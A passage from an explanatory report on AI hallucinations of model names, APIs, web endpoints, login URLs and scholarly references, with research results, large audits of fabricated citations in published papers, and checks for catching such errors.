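### Local servers and arbitrary model names

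Programs that run models on a user's own computer can accept names that no developer gave to a model. For example, requests to OpenVINO Model Server must include a model name, which OpenVINO's *OpenAI API chat/completions endpoint* describes as the name the server's administrator assigned to the configuration that runs the model. A successful request shows that the name is set up on that server, but not that any company released a model with that name.

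Another program, llama-server, is even less strict about names. Example requests for it use names such as `gpt-3.5-turbo` and `davinci-002`, which belong to OpenAI models that nobody can download. When the user has loaded a single model, the server answers with that model and the name seems to have no effect, so an invented name should work just as well. If the user starts the server in a mode that manages several models, it uses the name to choose among them.

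The same server can also fail to confirm a real model. According to Heiervang Technologies' *llama.cpp (llama-server)*, an unofficial compatibility guide, the server answers chat requests and can list the loaded model, but returns 404 if a program requests a single model's details by name. A checker that relied on that request would report every model as missing, even the loaded one.

### What status codes show

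A web server answers each request with a three-digit status code. Churilov's live check took 200 to mean that a package existed and 404 to mean that it didn't, and treated any other code as unknown. The Cargo Book specifies that registries should return 404, 410 ("Gone") or 451 ("Unavailable For Legal Reasons") for a package that does not exist.

| Response | What a checker can conclude |
|---|---|
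| 200 | The server returned something for this string |
| 401 | The server wants a login, so the check has not tested the name |
| 404 | This server found nothing at this address when asked |
| 410 or 451 | The item is unavailable, though it may have existed before |
| Rate limit, server error or timeout | Nothing about the name |

Even a 200 response may not mean that the server found the item. Some websites return 200 with a "not found" page, so a checker may need to read the page as well as the status code.

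Private registries often require a login for every request. When Cargo receives a 401 while fetching such a registry's settings, it retries with the user's credentials. A checker without credentials would get a 401 for both real and invented packages, so it would accept every name on that registry if it counted a 401 as a pass and reject every name if it counted a 401 as a failure.

A 404 needs similar care, because the checker may have used the wrong spelling, asked the wrong registry or called an address that the server doesn't support, as with llama-server. Someone could also get a 404 for a package that its developer has just published. The Cargo Book recommends that registries clear old copies of their index files from intermediate servers whenever the files change, because users may otherwise be unable to find new packages.

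Rate limits are a particular risk for large checks because a server may start refusing requests after the first few hundred. If the tool counts each refusal as a missing package, more names will look fabricated near the end of its list than near the start. Churilov avoided this by sending each server no more than one request per second.

### Stale lists and placeholders

A saved list of names avoids rate limits but goes out of date. It lacks newer packages, which caused some of the false rejections in Churilov's earlier versions, and it keeps names that a registry has since removed, which can cause false acceptances. A tool can reduce both errors by recording when it downloaded the list and checking any name that matters against the live registry.

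Live registries contain some entries with no usable software, such as the placeholders npm leaves where it has removed malware. A placeholder prevents outsiders from publishing new malware under that name, but the software the model described still isn't available. Churilov put these placeholders in a separate category, along with unpublished npm packages and PyPI projects with no files.

Fifteen npm names suggested by the models belonged to packages that had been unpublished, 14 of them before the models gave their answers. Two of the 15 were also recorded as malicious. A model may have learned such a name while the package was available, so it would be wrong to conclude that the package never existed, even though nobody can install it now.

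PyPI, by contrast, leaves no placeholder for the ten malicious packages whose names the models suggested, so a lookup alone can't distinguish those names from ones that nobody ever registered. Churilov identified the malicious packages by searching OSV, a public database of software vulnerabilities that also records malicious packages.

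## Evidence on model names, API endpoints and web addresses

AI models and web services have no complete public list like PyPI's or npm's. The evidence on their names is also much more limited than the evidence on packages or papers. For model names, it comes mainly from one case. Several controlled experiments cover API calls, but nearly all the models tested date from 2024 or earlier. The main figures for web addresses come from one company's test of 50 brands.

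### The model that Alibaba never released

According to the newsletter AI Weekly, a developer posted an audit in 2026 on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum about running language models locally. The developer had found 39 catalogue pages with matching specifications for a model called "Qwen 3 72B". The exact number is uncertain because it is one person's count, reported second-hand.

The model itself is easier to check, because the Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists eight models, and none has 72 billion parameters. Six are dense, meaning they use all their parameters for every token, and the largest is Qwen3-32B. The other two, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3-235B-A22B, are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The second number in each name is the number of parameters used per token, in billions.

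One online catalogue describes "Qwen3 72B" as a mixture-of-experts model with 12 billion active parameters. Most of its details resemble those of real Qwen models. The table compares them. Its release dates come from Qwen's GitHub page, and its details of the older model come from *Qwen2.5 72B Instruct*, a listing on OpenRouter, which sells access to many models.

| | Catalogue entry | Qwen2.5-72B (real) | Qwen3-235B-A22B (real) |
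|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 72 billion | 72 billion | 235 billion |
| Active parameters | 12 billion | 72 billion | 22 billion |
| Text it can handle at once | 128K tokens | 131K tokens | 128K tokens |
| Release | May 2025 | September 2024 | April 2025 |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 | Tongyi Qianwen | Apache 2.0 |

The two context lengths are probably the same, since 128 × 1,024 is 131,072. The size could have come from Qwen2.5, the previous series, and the licence and mixture-of-experts design from Qwen3. The name also breaks Alibaba's convention, because the name of a real model with these specifications would probably end in "A12B".

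### Why a web search seems to confirm the name

A search for "Qwen3-72B" returns models with that string in their names. One of them, *Qwen3-72B-Embiggened*, is a hobbyist's expansion of the real Qwen3-32B. The hobbyist first widened the layers by interpolating between existing values, then duplicated 16 of the 64 layers to make 80. The model card (description page) describes the result as matching the "full Qwen3-72B architecture", which a reader could easily take for an official design. According to the card, the expanded model performs worse than Qwen3-32B and is meant as a starting point for further training.

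A second card, *Qwen3-72B-Synthesis*, describes a blend of an expanded Qwen3-32B with Qwen2.5-72B. It opens with a warning that the model still doesn't work.

These are real models, but neither is the one in the catalogue. Both come from dense models, so they don't match the entry's 12 billion active parameters. A search for the name alone would seem to confirm the entry, but comparing the specifications would show a conflict.

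Parts of the first card also look machine-written. Its citation template still contains the placeholder "[Your Name]", and its usage section ends with a list of what "this updated version" adds, which looks like a chatbot's note on a revised draft. A chatbot may therefore have written the reference to a "full Qwen3-72B architecture" too, though the hobbyist could have written it.

A loose search for "Qwen3" and "72B" could return even Alibaba's technical report, because the report repeatedly compares the Qwen3 models with Qwen2.5-72B. A better check is to look for the model in the report's list of models or under Qwen's account on Hugging Face.

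### A real model declared nonexistent

A machine-written web page contains the opposite error, stating that Qwen3-8B does not exist. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* lists the model with 36 layers and a context length of 128K tokens. Someone who used that page as an existence check would reject a real model.

Outdated knowledge could explain both mistakes. The Qwen2.5 series had a 7B and a 72B model, whereas Qwen3 has an 8B but no 72B. A language model that had mostly learned the older sizes would treat "Qwen3-72B" as plausible and "Qwen3-8B" as implausible. This is a guess, because there is only one example of each error. Asking models from before and after April 2025 which Qwen3 sizes exist could test it.

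### What 39 matching pages can show

The technical report shows that the sites behind the thirty-nine matching pages can't have checked the facts properly and independently. Their agreement must have another source, so it isn't strong evidence for the model.

The sites may have used language models to write their entries, and those models might have filled the same gap in the same way. This does happen, as all five models in Churilov's package study invented the same 104 names. Alternatively, one site could have published the entry first and others copied it, or several could have bought the same data. Both explanations may be true, with a language model inventing the entry and other sites then spreading it.

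Apache 2.0 and 128K are obvious guesses for a large Qwen3 model, so the pages could agree on them through either copying or a shared habit among language models. The figure of 12 billion active parameters is much harder to guess, so if most of the 39 pages give it, copying is the more likely cause. It would also help to know when each page first appeared and whether several language models, with web search turned off, produce the same figures. If their answers varied widely, a shared habit could not explain the match.

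The number 39 also can't be turned into an error rate for catalogues, or for the models that may have written them, because it doesn't show how many catalogues left the model out. A large number of mentions may go back to a single mistake, as with the citation-only entries that Google Scholar creates for some nonexistent papers.

### Common and rare API calls

An API is the set of functions or addresses through which one program uses another. The evidence here is better because researchers can check a model's output against official documentation. Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation*, gave 12 models 622 short Python tasks, each requiring a particular function from Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud libraries. To estimate how familiar each function was, they counted how often its name appeared in relevant files in The Stack v2,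 a large public collection of code.

The table gives the share of tasks on which a model called the right function with acceptable arguments:

| Model | Common (over 100 uses) | Medium (11–100) | Rare (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.7% | 78.7% | 38.6% |
| DeepSeekCoder 33B | 90.2% | 70.0% | 34.8% |
| StarCoder2 15B | 88.8% | 57.3% | 24.7% |
| CodeGemma 2B | 79.5% | 26.7% | 4.5% |

Of GPT-4o's failed calls to rare functions, 53% named a function that didn't exist, 34% passed the wrong arguments to the right function, and 13% used a real function that did something else. GPT-4o invented a function in about a third of all tasks involving rare functions, including the ones it got right.

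The invented names follow the library's naming style and often reuse words from the request. For a code comment about getting the latest upgrade details of a deployment, CodeGemma 7B called `get_latest_upgrade_details`. The real function is `get_compose_deployment_upgrade_progress`, which would be hard to guess from the comment.

These models are old, and current ones probably do better on all three groups. The difference between common and rare functions is more likely to have lasted, since it matches the weakness with rare names that Jung and Gonen found in their experiments with planted terms.

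Jain and colleagues also tested using a name lookup to decide when a model needs help. They used a search tool designed to find the right documentation half the time. Giving its results to StarCoder2 3B on every task raised the success rate for rare functions from 11.6% to 46.1%, but lowered the rate for common ones from 84.4% to 67.3%, because irrelevant documentation misled the model.

They then fetched documentation only if the function the model had named was missing from the index. This restored the rate for common functions to 85.4%, but the rate for rare ones reached only 36.0%. The lookup passed some calls to real functions that were wrong for the task and some calls to the right function with the wrong arguments, so the model got no documentation for those calls.

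The researchers got better results by also fetching documentation when the model had given any part of the function's name a probability below 0.8. With both triggers, GPT-4o's overall success rate was 74.6%, compared with 66.4% without documentation and 51.5% when it received documentation every time. Software that can access a model's token probabilities can therefore use them to catch some errors that an existence check misses.

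### Invented endpoints of web services

A program uses a web API by sending a request to a URL, with a method such as GET for reading data or POST for sending it. *Benchmarking Web API Integration Code Generation* (Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues, 2025) describes 395 tasks, one for every endpoint of Asana, Google Calendar, Google Sheets and Slack. The models had to write each request in JavaScript from memory, and the researchers compared the URLs with the services' specifications, which are machine-readable lists of endpoints and their parameters.

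The table covers only requests that ran. The middle column is what remains after subtracting the other two from 100%:

| Model | Right URL | Real URL, wrong for the task | URL not in the specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78% | 13% | 9% |
| Code Llama 70B | 72% | 13% | 15% |
| StarCoder2 15B | 60% | 18% | 22% |
| CodeT5+ 16B | 32% | 29% | 39% |

A check against the specification would catch the invented URLs in the last column but accept the real but wrong URLs in the middle one. For GPT-4o, it would miss more than half of the wrong URLs. The better models in the table invent far fewer URLs, but a larger share of their wrong URLs exist in the specification.

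Checking the URL without the method isn't enough either. In 7% of GPT-4o's requests, the specification didn't define the chosen method for that URL.

*Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations via Retrieval-Augmented Generation and Constrained Decoding* (Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, added 28 tasks from real JavaScript files on GitHub, covering 11 services. Among the open models that could complete the code, an average of 31% of requests on the original tasks and 29% on the new ones used an endpoint that didn't exist.

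The models solved far more of the real-world tasks, 47% compared with 13%, probably because those tasks involved common uses of popular services. The rate of nonexistent endpoints barely changed, though 28 tasks are too few for a precise comparison. The rates include misspelled versions of real endpoints because the researchers didn't count these separately.

They tried two remedies. The first was a search tool that added the documentation of five endpoints to each prompt. The right endpoint was among the five for 95.2% of tasks, and the models invented fewer endpoints. On the real-world tasks, however, the number of correct requests barely changed, partly because the documentation led models to add parameters that the task didn't need.

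In the second remedy, constrained decoding, the software sets the probability of any token that would break the specification to zero before picking the next one. This eliminated nonexistent URLs, undefined methods and invented parameters. The share of correct requests on the original tasks also rose by 209% on average, but it started so low that many requests must still have been wrong. Those requests would all have passed a check against the specification, because constrained decoding only allows output that conforms to it.

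### What compilers, specifications and live calls catch

A compiler can often catch invented names for library functions before the program runs. A Java compiler, for example, rejects a call to a method that the library doesn't define. Python normally raises an error for a missing function only when it reaches the line that calls it, so developers use static checkers, which examine code without running it.

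*An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation of Code Library Hallucinations* (Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues, 2026) tested the static checkers Mypy and Pyright, along with a grammar built from library documentation, on code that six models, including GPT-4 and Qwen3 8B, wrote for three sets of programming problems. Detection rates for library hallucinations ranged from 14% to 85%, depending on the model and the problems. The paper counts some data type mistakes as hallucinations, along with nonexistent functions, modules and parameters, so these rates don't apply to invented names alone.

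The highest rates also make the tools look better than they are. The researchers read 200 failures from each set and checked why the tools had flagged them:

| Problem set | Flagged by Mypy or Pyright | Flagged for the right reason | Detectable in principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| DS-1000 | 56.7% | 37.6% | 77.0% |
| Odex | 19.0% | 4.0% | 70.5% |
| BigCodeBench | 23.0% | 10.0% | 48.5% |

The last column is the researchers' estimate of what any static checker could catch. Some of the other failures were due to flaws in the test problems. In Odex and BigCodeBench, Miranda-Pena and colleagues traced more than a third of the apparent hallucinations to problems that left out necessary information, such as the type of data the program would receive.

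Small differences in coding style can also hide an invented name. One model passed a nonexistent setting, `punctuation_pattern`, to `CountVectorizer`, a real text-processing tool. The grammar missed it because the program had imported the tool directly, so the call didn't include the library's name.

A compiler usually can't check a web endpoint, because the URL is ordinary text inside the program and the compiler has no information about which addresses the service accepts. A specification file supplies that information, but it may contain mistakes or be out of date. Maninger and colleagues had to correct several errors in the published specifications they used, and some rules appeared only in written descriptions that their software couldn't check.

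A live call tests the service as it is now. It can show that a path doesn't exist, as long as the checker has a valid login and interprets the status code correctly. But it may also send a message, delete a file or charge an account. Maninger and colleagues avoided these side effects by intercepting every request before it left their test environment, but this meant they never confirmed on the real servers which endpoints worked.

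A successful live call doesn't prove that the program used the right endpoint. If a user asks for a list of archived projects and the program requests all projects, the server will return a normal response. To catch that mistake, someone has to compare the result with what the user asked for.

### Login addresses given by chatbots

Web addresses can do more harm than API calls when a person is about to type in a password. In 2025, the internet security company Netcraft asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models where to log in to 50 well-known brands, using the kind of question that someone who had lost a bookmark might ask. The answers contained 131 distinct hostnames on 97 domains:

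| Who controlled the domain | Domains | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The right brand | 64 | 66% |
| Nobody, or the site was parked or inactive | 28 | 29% |
| An unrelated business | 5 | 5% |

Parked domains are registered but show only a placeholder page. The often-quoted figure of 34% combines the last two rows, but only 5% of the domains were working sites that belonged to someone else. The other 29% matter because an attacker could register the unclaimed ones and put up a fake login page.

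These figures count each domain once, however often the models gave it, so a typical user's risk could be well below 34% or above it. The test covered one family of models from one company, so it provides little evidence about chatbots that search the web before answering.

Checking whether an address responds would catch most unregistered domains, but the unrelated businesses and many parked sites would pass. The user needs to know who owns the domain, which is harder to determine than whether a package exists because companies often use several domains with no fixed naming rule.

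An invented path on a real domain carries less risk of this kind. If a model makes up a page on Slack's site, only Slack can decide what appears there. The reported results of the API experiments don't separate wrong URLs with an invented domain from those with only an invented path, so they don't show how common the riskier error is.

### Real model names that change hands

A real model name can also become dangerous. On Hugging Face, a model's full name combines an account name and a model name. Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported in 2025 that some account names became available again after their owners deleted the accounts. A new owner could then publish a different model under the old full name, and programs that loaded the model by name would get the replacement.

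A chatbot that had learned the original name would be recalling a real name, not fabricating one. But an exact lookup has the same weakness as it does for a fabricated package name that an attacker has registered. The creation date could reveal the change, but only if it is the new upload's date and the checker has the original model's date to compare it with.

Developers can reduce the risk by specifying an exact revision of a model as well as its name. If someone else takes over the name, the program won't find that revision, so it won't load the replacement.

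## Audits of references in published papers

Scholarly papers have much better registries than AI models or web services do, so researchers can check millions of published references. Two large audits published in May 2026 reported very different totals.

### Matching 111 million references

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Most of the papers came from three preprint servers: arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities). The rest were a 10% random sample of recent articles in PubMed Central, a large archive of peer-reviewed journal papers.

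They looked only for titles that don't exist, in four steps:

1. Their software searched for each title in an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and accepted any title that was similar enough. This matched 95.1% of the references.
2. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, removed unmatched entries that didn't look like academic works. That left 2.33% unmatched.
3. The software extracted the remaining titles again, more carefully, and repeated the search. That left 1.54%, or about 1.7 million references.
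4. They looked up the rest in Google Scholar. A reference passed if the search found a clearly matching record, or several papers that cited a work with the same title.

A reference with a real title passes even if its authors, journal and DOI are wrong. The method therefore misses recombined references like the one described earlier, which attributed a real paper to scholars who hadn't written it. Zhao and colleagues consider their estimates a likely lower bound, partly because their matching is lenient.

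### Why they count an excess

Some references that failed all four steps are real. When Zhao and colleagues inspected unmatched references by hand, they found formatting problems and works that the main databases don't index.

The share of references that could not be matched was fairly stable until late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and rose sharply in 2023. The researchers treat the earlier share as the method's ordinary error rate and count only the excess as fabricated. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 references failed to match in 2021 and 14 failed in 2025. Four of the 14 would be counted as fabricated and the other ten as ordinary matching errors, but the comparison doesn't show which are which.

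Labelling individual references takes much more work and would be impractical for 1.7 million of them. *Testing Our Foundations* picked out 904 references that seemed to cite computing-education venues and found no matching title in Semantic Scholar for 239 of them. It counted a reference as hallucinated only if repeated manual searches found no such publication and some of the reference's details were verifiably false.

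Counting the excess works only if ordinary errors stay about as common as before. If authors have started citing more sources that the databases don't cover, some of the excess is real works. Zhao and colleagues report that their results held under several alternative assumptions. They also found more fabrication in the arXiv subfields where authors seemed to use AI more for writing (a correlation of 0.44), which supports the idea that AI is a major cause.

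These are their estimates for August 2025:

| Source | Fabricated, per reference | Fabricated references that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

If the trends continued to December, the four sources took in 146,932 fabricated references in 2025. PubMed Central accounts for nearly two-thirds of the August total because it is so large. The SSRN count looks low for such a high rate. Together, the count and rate imply only about 40,000 SSRN references that month, out of 26.8 million in the whole dataset, so the data for recent SSRN papers may be incomplete.

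### An audit that labels each reference

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues labeled individual references in an audit that *The Lancet* published on May 7, 2026. It covers papers in PubMed Central's open-access collection from January 2023 to February 18, 2026. According to HealthDay (2026), these papers contained 125.6 million references, but the team checked only the 97.1 million that had a PubMed identifier, the number PubMed assigns to each article.

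CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes how software fetched the record behind each identifier and compared it with the details in the reference. If the two disagreed, the reference went through several filters to remove false alarms, then a search of PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. If the cited work turned up in any of them, it counted as real but wrongly identified. Otherwise, it counted as fabricated.

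The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. Its precision was 91%, so roughly 360 of them are probably real. Precision doesn't measure how many fabrications the software missed. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews, notes in Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) that the team validated its approach on 500 records, but she complains that many details of the method are missing.

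| Period | Papers with at least one fabricated reference |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 |

The often-quoted twelvefold increase refers to the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers, which rose from about 4 in 2023 to 51.3 in the last quarter of 2025 and 56.9 in early 2026. The share of papers affected rose about tenfold.

Both audits date the steep rise to mid-2024, some 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Topaz and colleagues point out that journals take 100 to 200 days to publish a submission. That can't be the whole explanation, because Zhao and colleagues found the same delay in preprints, which appear without this wait. They suggest that the rise came with later AI tools that search the web and compile citations automatically. Topaz's team also mentions paper mills (businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts) and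 changes in journal indexing as possible contributors.

### Why the totals differ so much

Zhao and colleagues estimate twice as many fabricated references in PubMed Central for August 2025 alone as Topaz's team found there in more than three years. Topaz's team checked about 39 references per paper, so 51.3 fabrications per 10,000 papers is about 0.013% of references. Zhao and colleagues' rate of 0.27% is about 20 times as high.

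Topaz's audit covered only references with a PubMed identifier, which is probably the main reason for the gap. An invented article has no identifier of its own, so a reference to it could enter the audit only if it carried another article's number. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's article suspects that software at publishers or PubMed Central attached many of those numbers by matching references too loosely. The reader also suspects that the most blatant fabrications are among the 23% of references that the audit left out. There are enough of those references to account for the gap. If they included every fabrication that Zhao and colleagues estimate for PubMed Central, only about 1.2% of them would be fabricated.

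*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) instead describes the requirement as a DOI or a PubMed identifier. Even under that rule, the audit would leave out every invented reference that has neither.

Topaz's filters discard doubtful cases, so Topaz's total is best read as a minimum. Zhao and colleagues' excess includes anything that has made references harder to match since 2022, so their larger estimate could be too high if citing habits have changed. It could also be too low because the matching is lenient. Preprint servers add to their total, but they can't explain a gap between the two estimates within PubMed Central.

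A third estimate is closer to the higher one. *Nature*'s journalists confirmed invalid references in 65 of some 4,000 publications, or 1.6%. Naddaf and Quill extrapolate from this to more than 110,000 of the roughly 7 million scholarly publications of 2025. Topaz's rate for 2025 is 0.2% of papers. In Zhao and colleagues' PubMed Central sample, the share of papers with a few unmatched references (up to a tenth of the list) rose by 1.4 percentage points. The three samples differ, but Topaz's audit seems likely to have missed most of the fabrications.

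### Real authors, invented titles

Most affected papers contain only a few fabricated references. In Topaz's audit, 2,564 of the 2,810 papers had one or two. Zhao and colleagues found that papers with mostly unmatched references had become only slightly more common, rising by 0.1 percentage points on arXiv and 2.0 on SSRN.

One exception is a 2025 paper on a urological operation, in which 18 of the 30 references that Topaz's team checked were fabricated. All 18 fitted the narrow surgical topic, named real urologists and were dated 2023 or 2024. The team also found two authors who appeared together on 11 papers in one surgical journal. Those papers contained 15 fabricated references in total, a pattern the team considers consistent with a paper mill.

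Some authors named in fabricated references are real people and others are invented. On arXiv, they were 22.2% less likely to match an existing researcher than the authors in real references. Those who did match had 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than authors in comparable real references. Their names probably appear more often in models' training data. Fabricated references also list fewer authors, and the last author, who is the most senior in many fields, is less often the more established one. These differences appear only in large samples and are of little use for judging a single reference.

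A reviewer who recognises a well-known name in the right field may therefore trust an unreliable reference. The person named can more easily spot the problem. Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who studies fabricated papers, told Naddaf and Quill that Google Scholar had notified him of a citation in a dental journal. The cited title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021 and never formally published, but the reference gave the journal as *Nature* and its DOI didn't lead to the preprint.

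Less experienced researchers are more likely to cite works that don't exist. Last authors on arXiv papers with such citations had published 62.1% fewer papers before 2023 than last authors on comparable papers. In PubMed Central, the difference was 27.4%. Papers by one author or a small team also had higher rates of nonexistent references.

The real references in affected papers are also skewed towards prominent researchers, which suggests that AI chose some of those too. These references all pass an existence check, even if the authors never read the cited work.

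### What passes moderation and peer review

Volunteer moderators screen submissions to arXiv with the help of automated tools. Zhao and colleagues analysed 30,981 manuscripts that the moderators rejected. By August 2025, 2.2% of the references in rejected manuscripts were fabricated, more than four times the rate in accepted ones. Even so, an estimated 78.8% of fabricated references got through moderation. arXiv's moderation isn't designed to audit reference lists, so moderators probably turned down many of the rejected manuscripts for other faults.

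To test whether journals catch fabricated references, the researchers took 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references and found their published versions in PubMed Central. The published versions still contained 85.3% of the preprints' fabricated references. The sample contains only papers that a journal eventually accepted, so this doesn't show that peer review misses 85.3% of fabrications. It leaves out any manuscript that an editor rejected over its references and nobody else published.

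Joe Shockman, whose company Grounded AI sells a reference checker, told Naddaf and Quill that the tool flags roughly ten times as many problem citations in submissions as in published work. Both findings can be true if journals reject many of the worst manuscripts but seldom correct the references in those they accept.

Rates were clearly lower in the most influential tenth of journals and clearly higher in the least influential tenth, but in between they varied from 0.11% to 0.24% with no consistent trend.

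Some editors have started checking references in submissions. Alison Johnston, who co-edits the *Review of International Political Economy*, rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references. She uses plagiarism software to find unusual references, then checks those by hand. Authors may not resubmit work that contained a fake reference. Springer Nature also withdraws such submissions, while Sage and Taylor & Francis may ask for a revision if the errors don't affect the conclusions or suggest wider misconduct.

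According to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026), publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers at the time of the audit, though many publishers may not have known of the problem.

### How citation-only entries weaken later checks

The last step of Zhao and colleagues' method accepts a title that several papers cite, even if nobody can find the work. A reference that a model invented can pass this step if one author publishes it and others copy it or get the same one from a chatbot. Google Scholar then lists it as a citation-only entry, and a later search finds several papers that cite it. The nonexistent paper credited to Williamson and Piattoeva, with its 43 citations, would probably pass.

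The rule keeps real works that Google Scholar lists only as citations from being counted as fabricated, but it now also hides the fabrications that authors repeat most. Zhao and colleagues found that references to nonexistent works already cited in Google Scholar have become much more common since 2024 in all four sources, so their own count probably leaves out a growing number of fabrications. Topaz's team also searched Google Scholar and would have made the same mistake wherever it accepted a citation-only entry.

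Authors can pick up a fabricated reference without using AI. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) traces one reference to a Google Scholar entry for a nonexistent paper supposedly presented at the computational linguistics conference ACL 2024. According to Tay, 41.5% of the 97 researchers surveyed for *GhostCite* (2026) paste in ready-made reference entries without checking them. *GhostCite* also warns that nonexistent works distort citation-based measures of research impact, such as the h-index.

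Some fabricated publications now have real DOIs that lead to actual documents. Maiberg (2026), in *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing*, reports on a study of names that language models often give to invented experts, such as Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen. The researchers found 1,655 records under such names on Zenodo, a repository run by CERN, where anyone with a free account can obtain a DOI. The records claim to come from journals that don't exist and give false publication dates. Google Scholar and Semantic Scholar index such names without verifying them.

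A DOI lookup correctly passes these records because each DOI leads to the document it identifies. But the lookup doesn't test the false claim that a real researcher published the document in a real journal. The names are only a clue that the claim is false, since real people may share them.

Polluted indexes also matter for AI research assistants that cite only papers they have retrieved. Tay found no invented references among 100 from two such tools, but warns that this protection fails if the index contains fake records. Zhao and colleagues add that developers often train models on the same open papers the team audited. Later models could then copy a name that an earlier model made up.

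### Medical reviews and government reports

Topaz's team found 16.7 fabricated references per 10,000 review articles, against 10.6 per 10,000 other papers. Reviews tend to have longer reference lists, so the rate per reference may not be higher. The higher count per review still matters because doctors and guideline committees rely on reviews to summarise studies they don't have time to read. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* (2026) explains that if a guideline relies on a review that cites invented studies, the evidence behind a treatment decision is compromised.

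Topaz says that some of the fabricated citations already appear in systematic reviews that inform clinical care. Columbia Nursing named no guideline or treatment that depended on one in its announcement, so harm to patients is a risk but hasn't been shown. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research ethics at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch that the audit was "simplistic", partly because it didn't separate references that support a paper's conclusions from incidental ones. He is more worried about AI-generated citations that aren't wholly invented but are inaccurate, biased or incomplete, because they are harder to detect.

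Invented references have also appeared in policy documents. According to the headline of a *Science* article cited by Zhao and colleagues, Trump administration officials downplayed fake citations in the US government's high-profile 2025 report on children's health. Retraction Watch found at least 14 fake references in a World Bank paper on obesity trends.

These are individual cases, and neither audit measured a rate for government reports. Zhao and colleagues expect fabrications to be more common in government reports, legal filings and company documents than in science, because those fields have fewer indexes and less review. This is plausible, but nobody has a comparable count.

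### arXiv's sanctions

In May 2026, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced a penalty for authors whose submissions contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check AI-generated text, such as hallucinated references, leftover chatbot remarks or placeholder data. The news site 404 Media reported that these authors are banned for one year, after which arXiv will take their papers only if a peer-reviewed venue has accepted them.

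arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, described somewhat milder terms to CERN Courier (2026) in July. Suspended authors can ask for reinstatement after the year, and only some of them will have to submit peer-reviewed work. The restriction typically ends after three such papers. arXiv normally holds all co-authors responsible, provided they agreed to be listed. If the authors are a collaboration of thousands, it lets the collaboration find and discipline whoever posted the paper.

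An estimated excess can't meet arXiv's standard of proof, because it doesn't show which references are fabricated. Someone has to confirm each case, and the estimate for August 2025 alone was more than 3,000 fabricated references on arXiv. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), research integrity experts welcome the ban but warn that it may be impossible to police at scale.

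Moderators also have to handle a growing number of papers. Submissions had doubled in two years, according to Gault (2026). In October, arXiv began limiting authors to two submissions a month, Gooding (2026) reported for the security company Socket. It still received 42,000 new papers that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

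### Retraction or correction

Researchers disagree about what should happen to a published paper that cites a work that doesn't exist. In a commentary on Topaz's audit, Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former editors of *JAMA* and *JAMA Pediatrics*, argue for retraction whenever a paper contains a hallucinated reference. They write that authors are responsible for everything in a paper and that retractions might make others check their references. Another argument is that nobody can have read a nonexistent work, so a fabricated reference casts doubt on the rest of the paper. Dietterich gives a similar reason for arXiv's ban.

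David Resnik, a research integrity specialist at the US National Institutes of Health, thinks the decision should depend on how much the reference supports the results. Topaz agrees, and told Retraction Watch that he would retract a paper if the fabrications were central to its conclusions. He gave the paper with 18 fabricated references as an example. For one or two incidental references he prefers a correction, since many are probably honest mistakes by people who didn't check what an AI tool gave them.

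Whether a fabricated reference amounts to misconduct is a separate dispute. Renee Hoch, head of publication ethics at the publisher PLOS, points out that misconduct involves intent, which an author's institution has to judge. Resnik and Hosseini propose treating some cases as data fabrication, because the references in a review or a study of citations can themselves be the data.

Most affected papers would have very different outcomes under the two policies, because 91% of those in Topaz's audit had only one or two fabrications. Publishers have already used both correction and retraction. The dental journal corrected the paper that had miscited Cabanac. One of the paper's authors said that the reference came from an AI suggestion and didn't affect the conclusions. According to Tay, Springer Nature retracted a machine-learning book in which it couldn't verify 25 of 46 references, and an article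 in which 12 of 14 references reportedly didn't exist.

Automatic retraction would also require more reliable checks. At 91% precision, about one in eleven references on Topaz's list is real, so an editor who acted on the list alone would retract some papers by mistake. Corrections also need care, because replacing one bad reference doesn't show that the authors read the others. Chris Graf, Springer Nature's research integrity director, told Naddaf and Quill that some authors can document how the error arose, for example through a translation tool, and show that the rest of the paper is sound. The publisher then corrects the paper, but Graf says that such references more often reflect broader problems with the content.

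## Tests of tools that verify references

Editors can correct or retract a paper only after someone finds its fabricated references. A large machine-learning conference may receive 10,000 submissions with about 50 references each, too many to check by hand, so some organisers use software. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) measured how often such tools accept false references and reject real ones.

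### How a tool reaches a verdict

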